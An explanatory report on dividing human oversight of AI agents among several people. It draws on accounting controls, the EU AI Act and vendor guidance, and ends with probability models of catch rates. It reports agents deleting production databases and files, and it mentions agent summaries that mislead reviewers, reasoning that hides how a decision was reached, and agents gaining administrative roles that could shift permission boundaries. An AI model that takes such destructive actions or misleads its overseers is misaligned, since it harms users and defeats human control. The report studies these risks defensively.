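# Does splitting oversight roles across several people strengthen or dilute human control of AI agents?

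## The jobs involved in overseeing an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent told to cut a company's cloud bill may list the servers, read the logs, write a script, run it and check the bill again. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the risks of such agents, including that they silently delete files, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised payments.

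Human oversight is the usual safeguard for AI agents, and in some settings the law requires it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when it creates a risk. Under this definition, one person can watch the agent, approve its actions and answer for the result, or an organisation can give those jobs to different people. People disagree about whether dividing the jobs increases or reduces human control over the agent, partly because they can be divided in several quite different ways.

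### One deletion, four jobs

Suppose a software company lets an agent clean up its cloud storage. The agent finds a storage volume that no program seems to use and issues a command to delete it. The volume actually contains the production database, the live record of customers' bookings and payments. The company's software blocks the command until a person approves it.

It could not do this for every command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Deleting a volume is a good candidate for a human decision.

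The observer watches what the agent does and notices problems. Here, an engineer reading the activity log sees that a booking arrived on the volume two minutes ago, so something is still using it. The relay passes the observer's information to whoever decides. This might be a shift lead who writes a message about it. The approver must consent before the action goes ahead. Here that is a database administrator, who chooses between two buttons on a screen. The outcome owner must answer for the result, regardless of who watched or approved. In this company that is the head of infrastructure, who will have to speak to customers if their bookings vanish.

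Observing and approving differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person whose consent the process requires to a gate, and a person who can only interrupt a running process to a switch. When an agent tries to delete a database while the person is at lunch, the deletion waits if it needs approval but goes ahead if the person only has a stop button. An observer therefore fails by missing something, while an approver can fail by clicking "approve" without real judgement, which Baum and Laux do not count as oversight.

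All four are roles, and one person can fill several of them. Where the observer is also the approver, the relay's job disappears.

### Three ways to staff the same request

In the simplest arrangement, one developer does every job. She starts the agent, follows the log, receives the deletion request, decides whether to approve it and answers for what happens. No information is lost in a handover, because the person who followed the log also makes the decision. But if she is tired, mistaken or dishonest, nobody else is there to stop a bad decision.

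In a redundant check, several people do the same check. For example, three engineers each receive the deletion request with the same log, and any of them can reject it. The smallest version is a four-eyes rule, which requires two people to each check or approve an action. Its value depends on the second person forming their own opinion, so some organisations use a blind check, in which the second person doesn't know the first person's verdict.

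When oversight roles are divided, each person does a different part of the work. For example, an engineer watches the agent, a shift lead passes on what the engineer reports, an administrator approves the agent's actions, and the head of infrastructure is accountable for the outcome. The administrator may never open the agent's log, in which case the quality of the decision depends on the shift lead's message.

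People often confuse redundant checks with divided roles because both can satisfy the same rule. Suppose a company requires two people to take part in every deletion. Two engineers who both review the request meet this requirement, and so do an engineer who watches the log and an administrator who approves the deletion. When two engineers review the request, the second can catch a problem the first misses, so the database is lost only if both miss it. When the administrator relies on the engineer watching the log, the database is lost if that engineer misses the problem. Involving a second person can also add a point of failure here, because the engineer may see the problem but the warning may arrive late, be garbled or go unread.

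Divided roles have a different purpose, which is clearest when someone is dishonest. Segregation of duties is the internal-control rule that no one person controls all the steps needed to commit and conceal an error or fraud. The developer, for example, might have altered some payments and wanted to delete the database to hide it. Working alone, she could steer the agent towards the volume and approve the deletion herself. With a separate approver, she would have to deceive that person or persuade them to collude, which means agreeing with someone in a separate role to defeat the control that separates them.

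A company can combine the designs, for instance by having a separate observer and two approvers who each decide without knowing the other's decision. This increases salary costs and waiting time.

### The case for a split and the case against it

The best argument for a split is probably independence. Baum and Laux argue that a person whose input the process needs is an actor inside it, which makes it harder for them to view it from outside. They see conflicts of interest in that position, and a danger of automation bias, which means accepting what an automated system says or does without checking it against other information. A developer who has followed the agent's reasoning all morning and wants the clean-up finished will find it hard to doubt the agent's description of the volume as unused. Baum and Laux suggest that a structurally independent overseer at another level of the organisation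 can provide an outside view. They also concede that having a separate person oversee the agent in real time is sometimes infeasible, and that layers of oversight reduce the tension but don't remove it.

Expertise is another reason to split oversight. Gaube and colleagues write that distributing oversight "may often be a key requirement" for making it effective. They imagine an operator who monitors single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who study the system's behaviour over time and a compliance officer. In the storage example, the database administrator might recognise a live volume from its name alone, and the people who built the agent might know that it tends to misread permission errors, but one person is unlikely to have both kinds of knowledge.

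Overseeing an agent can also overload a single user. Mitchell and colleagues describe the ordinary user as having to pursue their own goal while granting the agent permissions, judging its choices and foreseeing the consequences. One result is approval fatigue, in which a person who must approve many requests pays less attention to them. This is a reason to take some jobs off the user, although the remedies they favour are mostly better interfaces, training and staff rotation, none of which requires dividing roles.

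Critics of splitting can point first to the information lost in handovers. The observer knows that a booking arrived two minutes ago. The shift lead, who has other things to do, writes only that the volume "may be in use", and the administrator finds that note under thirty other requests. Nobody has been especially careless, but the administrator hasn't been told about the booking, which would have settled the matter.

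Effort may weaken too. Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because others share it, and diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. An engineer who skims the request because two colleagues will also read it is loafing. If the engineer reads it properly and suspects a mistake, but keeps quiet because a colleague is bound to object, that is diffusion of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffusion of responsibility across two designated overseers when they wrote out the roles and decision thresholds for an AI system that scores job interviews. Because this was a desk exercise, it shows that designers can anticipate the problem but not how often it happens.

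Adding people also does little to prevent a common-mode failure, in which one cause, such as a misleading screen, defeats several checkers at once. If the approval screen describes the volume as an "unused test volume" and all three engineers rely on that description, a fourth engineer with the same screen adds very little. A blind check does not solve this either, because it keeps the checkers from copying each other but the same screen can still mislead each of them.

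The two sides are partly arguing about different designs. Loafing is mainly a risk when several people do the same check, and losing information is mainly a risk when they have different roles. Separating the steps makes it harder for one person to do wrong alone, but having two people merely watch side by side does little to prevent this. So evidence that one kind of split works or fails does not necessarily apply to another.

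### What counts as stronger or weaker control

The number of people involved is a poor measure of control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by what it achieves, including detection, the quality of interventions and the time they take, rather than by whether there is an approval button.

The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that a checker, or a group of checkers, stops. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the overseers stop 9 of those 10, the catch rate is 90 per cent. Noticing a harmful action doesn't count unless it is stopped, so an observer whose warning never reaches the approver doesn't raise the group's catch rate.

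The rate of wrongly blocked actions is the share of harmless actions that the overseers stop. It has to be read alongside the catch rate, because an approver who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but has in effect switched the agent off. If the overseers in the example also block 99 of the 990 harmless requests, they wrongly block 10 per cent, and more than nine in ten of all their rejections are mistakes. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. A person who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more harmful actions and wrongly block more harmless ones. A group's decision rule has a similar effect. If any one of three engineers can veto a deletion, the group will tend to stop more harmful and more harmless actions than a single engineer would. If all three must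 object, it will tend to stop fewer of both.

The third measure is the time to stop an agent, counted from the start of the harmful behaviour. There may be only seconds to act. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, with one command in nine seconds, according to the founder's account as reported by Futurism. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Nine seconds is too short for an observer to write to a relay who writes to an approver, and probably too short for most people watching alone. Only a gate or a limit fixed in advance is of much use against actions that fast. In 100 seconds, an observer with a stop button might save a good part of the files, but one who must first ask permission might save none.

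The last measure is whether one identifiable person can explain the result and answer for it. A split strengthens control when it improves some of these four measures without worsening others, and dilutes control when it worsens some without improving others. Many real arrangements will improve some measures and worsen others. For example, a second approver may raise the catch rate but slow everything down.

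### Many hands, and who has to answer

Answerability needs more explanation than the other measures because of an old argument that it tends to fail in organisations. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual solutions, assigning responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole. He preferred to judge each person separately, using a causal test of whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome and a volitional test of whether they acted without the excuse of ignorance or compulsion.

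In the case of the lost database, for example, it can be true that the observer reported the booking, the relay passed the report on, the approver received a message that did not sound urgent, and the head of infrastructure approved nothing.

When any one of several approvers can release a deletion, the one who does so has a weak excuse in saying that a colleague would have approved it too. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that if this excuse works for one person it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and argue that people are too quick to claim a shortfall in individual responsibility "in principle", and that such claims arise mainly from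 the method used to look for one.

Thompson's own remedy for organisational failures is to divide responsibility among more people and define each person's role more precisely. Some of these people would be overseers who watch over the organisation's structure and correct it. He wants the overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these qualities conflict, because the people who know an organisation best often learned about it from friends inside it.

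*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates answerability for an agent's action, which is an obligation to explain and justify it, from blameworthiness, which means being a fitting target of blame or resentment. An answerable person may show that the conduct was not at fault, or may admit the fault and offer an excuse. The question of blame arises only if both replies fail. On this account, a person can be answerable even for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, if their role required them to guard against that kind of harm, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

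Baum and colleagues also insist that responsibility "is not a pie". The person who deploys an agent and the company that supplies it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If the same were true of colleagues who share oversight, dividing the work would not have to reduce anyone's responsibility. But Baum and colleagues develop their account for a single person in charge of one or more agents, and say it would need further work to cover several people who share oversight. The account explains what answering for harm involves, but not whether a group of overseers will include someone able to do it.

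A named owner may still be unable to explain a failure. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, and of overseers who become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations. A head of infrastructure who could not read the agent's log and had no say in which commands needed consent can sign the incident report and apologise to the customers, but cannot explain why the failure happened. The lone developer who approved the deletion by mistake can explain it, so her company has stronger control on this one measure, even though it also lost its database.

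## What internal-control standards and AI rules require

Accountants have long divided work so that one person cannot both take money and hide the theft. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covers how to do this in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), commonly called the Green Book. Federal executive agencies must follow it, and companies, charities and local governments may adopt it. The current edition took effect with fiscal year 2026.

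Segregation of duties, as GAO describes it, means that managers assign different people to authorise a transaction, process and record it, review it, and handle any assets involved.

### Paying a supplier

Suppose a wholesaler buys pallets for $18,000. The purchasing manager approves the order. A warehouse worker counts the pallets when they arrive and signs a delivery note. An accounts clerk compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery note, then records the debt. The treasurer, who alone can send money from the company's bank account, pays it. At the end of the month, a controller compares the bank statement with the accounts.

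Suppose the clerk invents a supplier, gives it his own bank details and writes an invoice for $18,000. If he did all five jobs, he could approve the order, sign for pallets that never arrived, pay himself and record the money as packaging costs. He would also do the monthly comparison, and the records would match. With the jobs divided, he has an invoice but no order or delivery note. To get paid, he needs somebody else to lie for him or a treasurer who pays without checking for them.

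A treasurer who can make payments alone but can't write accounting entries could send herself $18,000. She couldn't record a false explanation for the payment, so the controller would find money missing with no invoice behind it. Separating the two roles doesn't prevent the theft, but it makes the theft hard to conceal. GAO calls a control preventive if it acts before the harm and detective if it finds the harm afterwards. It tells managers to consider preventive controls first, partly because recovering a bad payment is expensive and sometimes impossible.

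Dividing the work can also help catch honest mistakes if the second person has information that didn't come from the first. If the clerk types $81,000 instead of $18,000, a treasurer who opens the original order will probably notice, but one who sees only the clerk's payment list has nothing to compare the figure with.

GAO separately describes multilevel authorisation, in which several levels or units of an organisation must approve riskier transactions. This is closer to a four-eyes rule. If the wholesaler required two managers to approve large orders and let one of them control the bank account, it would have more approvers but still have poor segregation of duties.

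### Collusion, override and small organisations

GAO accepts that collusion may defeat the separation of duties entirely. If the clerk and the purchasing manager agree to share the $18,000, they can produce both an invoice and an order. They still lack a delivery note, so they may have to recruit the warehouse worker too. Each separated duty can raise the number of accomplices a thief needs.

Management override happens when a manager circumvents the controls, for example when a finance director tells the treasurer to pay at once and promises the paperwork later. GAO thinks segregation of duties reduces this risk but cannot fully prevent it, because employees may act together. It also lists human error and faulty judgement among the reasons even a well-designed system gives "reasonable, not absolute, assurance".

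Some organisations have too few people to separate the duties. GAO suggests they add levels of review for important processes, check randomly selected transactions against their documents, count assets periodically, or check supervisors' reconciliations. It also notes that managers in small organisations tend to be more involved in the work and to deal with staff directly, which can itself strengthen control.

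Even in accounting, then, separating duties is a strong default that has substitutes. GAO requires managers to follow the principle that they should design controls to reduce risk to an acceptable level. *The Green Book*, its web guide to the standard, explains that the passages beneath each principle, including the one on segregation of duties, are application guidance. A start-up with one developer and one AI agent could not separate many duties, but the founder could still check a random sample of the agent's actions every week.

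### Fitting the duties to an AI agent

GAO already applies segregation of duties to computer systems, suggesting, for example, that different people design, test and install a new system. Its guidance on AI is less detailed. In a footnote, GAO tells managers who rely on AI to inform or execute decisions to control the risks from the AI's data sources and data processing. The guidance does not address whether an AI agent can hold one of the separated duties, so any mapping is an analogy. For the agent that is trying to delete a storage volume, the mapping might look like this.

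| Duty | Paying a supplier | Deleting a storage volume |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | The purchasing manager approves the order | The approver consents to the deletion |
| Executing and recording | The clerk processes and records the invoice | The agent issues the command and a log records it |
| Custody | The treasurer controls the bank account | Whoever holds the credentials that can delete the volume, which may be the agent |
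| Reviewing | The controller compares the bank statement with the accounts | The observer reads the log, during the task or afterwards |

The table doesn't include the relay or the outcome owner. The Green Book covers them in separate principles on internal communication and on holding individuals accountable. So a company could separate all four duties properly and still have nobody who reliably carries a warning to the approver.

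The analogy starts to fail when an agent holds the permissions of several roles. An agent that handles purchasing may have access to the order system, the invoices and the bank account, because it needs all three to finish the job. If a forged invoice misleads it, it can carry the mistake through every step without a second person checking, even if the purchasing manager, the clerk and the treasurer still have separate duties on paper.

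Software can limit which roles an AI agent holds, though the limits may have gaps. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities and permissions. Microsoft blocks agents from some of the most powerful administrative roles, including Global Administrator. The tester found that an agent could still receive other administrative roles, such as Exchange Administrator and Windows 365 Administrator, and that a Windows 365 Administrator can manage security groups. If an organisation uses those groups to decide who may do what, an agent with that role could change the boundaries between roles.

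Many systems enforce separation of duties by comparing accounts, so that the account that made a request cannot also approve it. AI agents complicate this check. If an agent runs under a developer's login, the log attributes its commands to her, and the agent may inherit any approval rights she has. Giving the agent its own account makes the log clearer, but the agent can then request a deletion from its account and the developer can approve it from hers. The software counts two parties, even though the only person involved is the developer who told the agent what to do.

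The approver may also depend on a summary that the agent wrote. GAO has a category for controls like this, in which a person acts on information processed by a computer system, for example by authorising a payment in an automated workflow. Such a control can be no better than the information. In the supplier payment, the delivery note is useful because it comes from the warehouse, not the clerk. When an agent asks to delete an "unused test volume", it supplies both the request and the evidence for it.

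Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote the 2026 Singapore Consensus and its companion report on AI agents, cite Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks on this weakness, in which a harmless-looking summary exploits the reviewer's automation bias. They also cite Anthropic research suggesting that an agent's reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so reading that reasoning is only a partial remedy. A better equivalent of the delivery note would be the storage provider's record of when a program last wrote to the volume. The companion report also describes an IBM framework in which auxiliary agents monitor the main agent, so that people need not rely on what the main agent reports about itself. The auxiliary agents may also make mistakes.

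Finally, segregation of duties works partly through fear of being caught. GAO notes that controls can deter fraud by making detection and prosecution more likely. A clerk may not steal because he expects the controller to find out. Nobody can prosecute an agent, so this deterrent works only on the people who direct it. Late detection also helps less with agents. A bank can sometimes recover a payment that the controller questions at the end of the month, but a company can't restore a database that an agent deleted if it has no backup.

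The mapping probably holds best for custody, where access controls can enforce the separation. If the agent has no credentials that can delete a volume until the approver releases them for one command, it cannot complete the deletion alone, however persuasive its summary is. But the approver still has to judge the request correctly.

### Two people for one identification

The EU AI Act is more specific about numbers, but only in one case. Its Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. For most high-risk systems, the article sets no minimum number of overseers and does not require the observer and the approver to be different people,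 so one competent person could do both.

The exception is Article 14(5), which concerns remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act or decide on the basis of an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule applies only to systems under point 1(a) of the Act's Annex III, and the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes those whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Unlocking a phone with a face is therefore outside the rule, as the European Commission's *Recital 17* explains. Covered systems typically observe many people at once and help identify them without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of face or voice recognition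 that finds public figures in media archives. If a broadcaster's system picks out a politician in old footage of a riot, two employees must each confirm the match before the broadcaster acts on it.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas could deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception may remove the second check in some of the cases where it matters most.

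Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, softens the requirement further. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic log entries of the separate verifications could be enough.

In this report's terms, Article 14(5) is a four-eyes rule with a redundant check, not segregation of duties, because both people answer the same question about the same face. The article requires them to verify separately but doesn't clearly require a blind check, because it doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. Whether two people match faces better than one is an empirical question.

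The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 without changing the wording of Article 14. Legislators cited delays in the technical standards that companies need to comply. A system on the market before the new date will come under the Act's high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

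Article 14(5) covers an AI agent only if the agent works as one of these identification systems or acts on the results of one. It does not cover the agent cleaning up cloud storage, and it would not cover an agent that pays suppliers, however large the payments.

### Splitting oversight between organisations and over time

Guidance on AI agents tends to divide oversight differently. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the Singapore Consensus, and its companion report assigns tasks mainly to organisations. The agent's developer should build the screens people use to oversee it and the mechanisms that make it pause for human input. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, should choose the forms of oversight and decide how much risk calls for intervention. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep oversight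 coherent across them.

This leaves open whether one engineer at the deployer should both watch the agent and approve its actions. Bengio and colleagues list four forms of oversight: approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, review in batches and review with help from AI. A company could assign all four to one person or each to a different person.

They are more definite about which actions need consent. They cite a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, that lists unusual behaviour and user-defined boundaries as well as high-stakes and irreversible actions. Existing products also vary the form of consent. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before some actions, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines certain high-risk tasks.

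The recommendations on stopping an agent include some division of duties, but it is between people and the machine. The shutdown mechanism should run outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with it. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs should be responsible for reversing the damage. That may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. If it is both, they could lose time during an outage deciding who should make the repair.

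The companion report covers agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. It excludes agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. This makes the report less useful to anyone hoping to apply segregation of duties to AI agents, because accountants developed that control largely for insiders with goals of their own.

The framework that Gaube and colleagues developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, allows more scope for dividing oversight among people. They want organisations to assign oversight explicitly and train the people who do it. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for patterns and redesign the system. They also include compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

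In their medical example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a scan and corrects the report for that patient. Clinical safety officers look at trends across many scans. A governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. If the radiologist can't fix a problem herself, she can raise it with another layer of oversight.

At the wholesaler, the purchasing manager, clerk and treasurer all handle the same payment, and each can hold it up. The safety officers, however, may see the radiologist's case weeks later, as one number in a chart, so their work can prevent later errors but usually not the one in that case. A company with a real-time overseer and a compliance officer might believe that two people could stop each action when only one could.

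Gaube and colleagues also define the positions in their framework as roles, not individuals, so the same person may use an AI system and oversee it, as the radiologist does. An accountant would be wary of letting one person carry out a transaction and review it. But the framework is mainly concerned with the AI system's mistakes, which the radiologist usually has no reason to hide, so the two views disagree less than they seem to. If the hospital paid her for every scan she finished, she would have a motive to accept the tool's reports too quickly, and the accountant's objection would be much stronger.

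### Separate roles in products for managing agents

Some companies build separate human roles into the software they sell for managing agents. Microsoft's Entra system gives each agent identity up to three kinds of responsible party. An owner handles the technical side, including the agent's credentials and settings. A sponsor answers for the agent's business purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. A manager can request access on its behalf. Only the sponsor is compulsory when someone creates the identity.

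The division between owner and sponsor partly resembles segregation of duties. The owner can change an agent's authentication settings. The sponsor cannot, but can disable the agent and question whether it should exist. Microsoft warns administrators that without explicitly assigned sponsors and owners, no human is accountable when an agent gathers excessive permissions or behaves strangely during a security incident.

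In practice the separation can be weaker. A user who creates an agent without naming a sponsor normally becomes its sponsor, so the person who built the agent may also judge whether it should continue. An agent's owner, which may be a person or another piece of software, can change its sponsors. A group can serve as sponsor, and every member then has the sponsor's rights. This keeps the role filled when someone leaves, but it may also diffuse responsibility.

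None of these roles involves approving individual actions. In the storage example, the sponsor might be the head of infrastructure, who decided in March that the company needed a clean-up agent. The sponsor's role would not include seeing the deletion request in June. Microsoft's sponsor is therefore closest to the outcome owner, although the sponsor's duties concern the agent's purpose, access and lifespan more than each result.

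In *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a different division, based on the risk of each proposed change to an agent. Small edits to the agent's instructions need only automated tests. Connecting the agent to a new tool also needs a colleague's review. Giving the agent more autonomy, or changing the model it runs on, needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

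The highest tier combines the two designs. The technical lead and the business owner must both approve the change, as under a four-eyes rule, but they have different knowledge. The technical lead can judge whether the agent will misuse a new permission, and the business owner can judge how much harm a mistake would do.

AWS warns that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that people bypass them in emergencies. It runs automated tests first so that nobody spends time on a change that would fail anyway. When an approver doesn't answer, AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. Automatic approval after a delay makes the approval step work like a stop button, because the change goes ahead unless somebody objects in time.

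These approvals also come before the agent starts work. After careful thought and a successful test, a technical lead and a business owner might agree in March to let the agent delete storage volumes. They would not review the command that destroys the database in June unless the company had also required approval for individual deletions.

### Prudence and proof

These documents are good evidence of what experienced people consider prudent. Their agreement should count for a little less than their number suggests, because they draw on each other. The Green Book adapts an older framework from a committee of private-sector accounting bodies. Gaube and colleagues describe their work as partly a response to laws such as Article 14, and Bengio and colleagues cite Article 14 and the practices of companies that make agents.

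Following the advice does not prove that it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says human oversight requirements are particularly difficult to put into practice and test. It foresees methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A broadcaster whose log shows two confirmations for each of 500 identifications would do well on a checklist. To measure its catch rate, someone would have to plant false matches among the real ones and count how many the two employees stopped. One employee working alone would then have to check the same matches for comparison.

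Such comparisons are hard to make inside a working organisation. GAO acknowledges that when controls are part of a process, their benefits and costs are difficult to isolate. If the wholesaler loses no money to fraud this year, the reason may be that dividing duties prevented theft or that its employees were honest.

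## What mathematical models predict

Probability models can show how much a second overseer could strengthen or weaken control and which facts that depends on, but they can't establish the actual effect in a real organisation.

### Three vetoes or a chain of three

Suppose an engineer who reads an AI agent's requests stops 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Her catch rate, p, is 0.9, and she misses a share 1 − p, or 0.1. Now suppose n equally good engineers each read every request, and any one of them can stop it. A harmful request gets through only if all n miss it. If they work independently, so that one engineer's miss makes another's no more likely, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the group's catch rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.9, two engineers stop 99 per cent of harmful requests and three stop 99.9 per cent.

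Divided roles follow a different formula, in which the success rates multiply. Suppose an observer has to notice the problem, a relay has to pass the warning on, and an approver, who consents unless warned, has to act on it. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the group stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73 per cent, of harmful requests. To match one engineer who does the whole job and catches 90 per cent, each person would have to succeed about 96.5 per cent of the time. That may be possible, since somebody who only watches will probably notice more than somebody who also has a clean-up to finish, but the gain from specialising has to offset the losses at the handovers.

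A company can use the same formula to decide what to change. Adding a second observer raises the chain's catch rate from 73 to about 80 per cent. Removing the relay instead, so that the observer writes directly to the approver, raises it to 81 per cent and saves a salary. If the approver can also check requests herself, and would stop half of the harmful ones without a warning, the original chain stops about 82 per cent.

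The number of wrongly blocked actions moves in the opposite direction. The table covers 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. It again assumes that people judge independently, and that each person also objects to 10 per cent of harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 9.0 | 99 |
| Three engineers, any one can stop a request | 9.99 | 268 |
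| Three engineers, two must object | 9.72 | 28 |
| Three engineers, all must object | 7.29 | 1 |

The last row also describes a chain in which the observer, the relay and the approver each judge the request. If the relay instead only forwards warnings, and loses a tenth of them whether true or false, the chain still stops 7.29 harmful requests but blocks about 9 harmless ones, because only two people are filtering out false alarms.

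The arrangement of roles also affects response time. If a warning must pass through three people in turn and each needs 20 seconds, it takes a minute. If three engineers work at the same time with separate stop buttons, the agent stops as soon as the fastest one presses theirs. If the agent needs consent from all three before it acts, it has to wait for the slowest one to respond.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

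In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied the same trade-off for organisations that choose projects. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it accepts to a higher bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can go to the other. If one decision-maker accepts a given project with probability a, the hierarchy accepts it with probability a² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − a)². The polyarchy's probability minus the hierarchy's is 2a(1 − a), which is never negative. So a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does.

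The terms "hierarchy" and "polyarchy" can be misleading when the projects are an agent's requests. Three engineers who each have a veto form a hierarchy in this sense, even if they have the same rank, because all three must let a deletion through. The observer, relay and approver look like a hierarchy on an organisation chart, but they behave like a polyarchy because the deletion goes ahead if any one of them fails to do their part.

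Which arrangement is better depends on the stakes and on how common harmful requests are. With the error rates used above, giving each of two engineers a veto stops 1.8 more of the 10 harmful requests than requiring both to object before a request is blocked, but it also blocks about 178 more of the 990 harmless ones. Individual vetoes are therefore worth having only if the average harmful request does more than 99 times as much damage as the average harmless one does good. Deleting the production database easily meets that threshold, but deleting a duplicate log file probably doesn't. The threshold is lower if the agent can resubmit a blocked request with better evidence, because blocking a harmless request then only delays its benefit.

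In an earlier version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be the more plausible ones. They were considering whole economies, where another firm can take up a project that one firm mistakenly rejects. Oversight of irreversible actions differs because the harm from an occasional bad acceptance may outweigh the benefits of all the good ones.

Their basic comparison assumes that both decision-makers are equally good and that each evaluates the project from scratch. If decision-makers never erred, the two systems would perform identically. They also stress that people communicate imperfectly, so two people are not equivalent to one person who can absorb twice as much information in a month as either of them. The multiplication in the chain is a crude way to model this.

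The best choice may lie between the two extremes. In the table, requiring two objections out of three does better than the lone engineer on both measures. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their analysis to committees and worked out the best size and level of consensus, given the cost of each evaluation. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same models, concludes that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

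*Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) is even more optimistic. It finds that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, can decide perfectly even if each is very fallible, as long as their judgements are better than random. The only obstacle is cost. A three-out-of-five vote among the engineers above would stop about 99.1 per cent of harmful requests and block under 1 per cent of harmless ones. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in human organizations*, was less enthusiastic about a related engineering theorem on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, pointing out that it requires infinitely many parts. It also requires the parts to fail independently, and people who work in the same office and read the same screen often don't fail independently.

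### One misleading screen

Suppose that in 5 per cent of harmful requests, the approval screen describes the action so misleadingly that no engineer relying on it could object. Then the group can catch at most 95 per cent of harmful requests, however many engineers it has and however well they judge the rest.

The catch rate nears its ceiling quickly as engineers are added. If each engineer still catches 90 per cent of harmful requests overall, two catch 94.7 per cent and three catch just under 95. The formula for independent checkers would give 99.9 per cent for three, so one harmful request in 1,000 would get through instead of one in 20.

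Giving a reviewer a different source of information can help more than choosing a more skilled reviewer. Suppose one of these engineers works with a colleague who stops only 60 per cent of harmful requests but checks the storage provider's own records, so her misses are unrelated to what the screen shows. Together they stop 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96 per cent, which is more than any number of excellent engineers could stop using the screen alone.

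Shared failures do less harm to a chain. If the observer, relay and approver tend to fail on the same requests, fewer requests are lost because only one of them failed. With the same 5 per cent of requests that all three miss, and the same individual rates, the chain stops about 81 per cent of harmful requests, up from 73. The vetoes still stop more, but the result means that independence helps mainly when checks are redundant.

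Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that share an external cause from cascading failures, in which one failure causes the next. A misleading screen that all the engineers see is an external cause. A cascade starts when the first engineer writes "looks fine" and the others trust her. Having each engineer check without seeing the others' verdicts would prevent the cascade.

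### When a second checker makes the first one worse

The calculations so far assume that each person's catch rate is the same whether or not anyone else is checking. But people may check less carefully when they know a colleague is also checking. Suppose one person working alone has catch rate p, and each of two people has a lower rate r. The pair does no better than the one person if 1 − (1 − r)² = p, which gives a break-even rate of r = 1 − √(1 − p).

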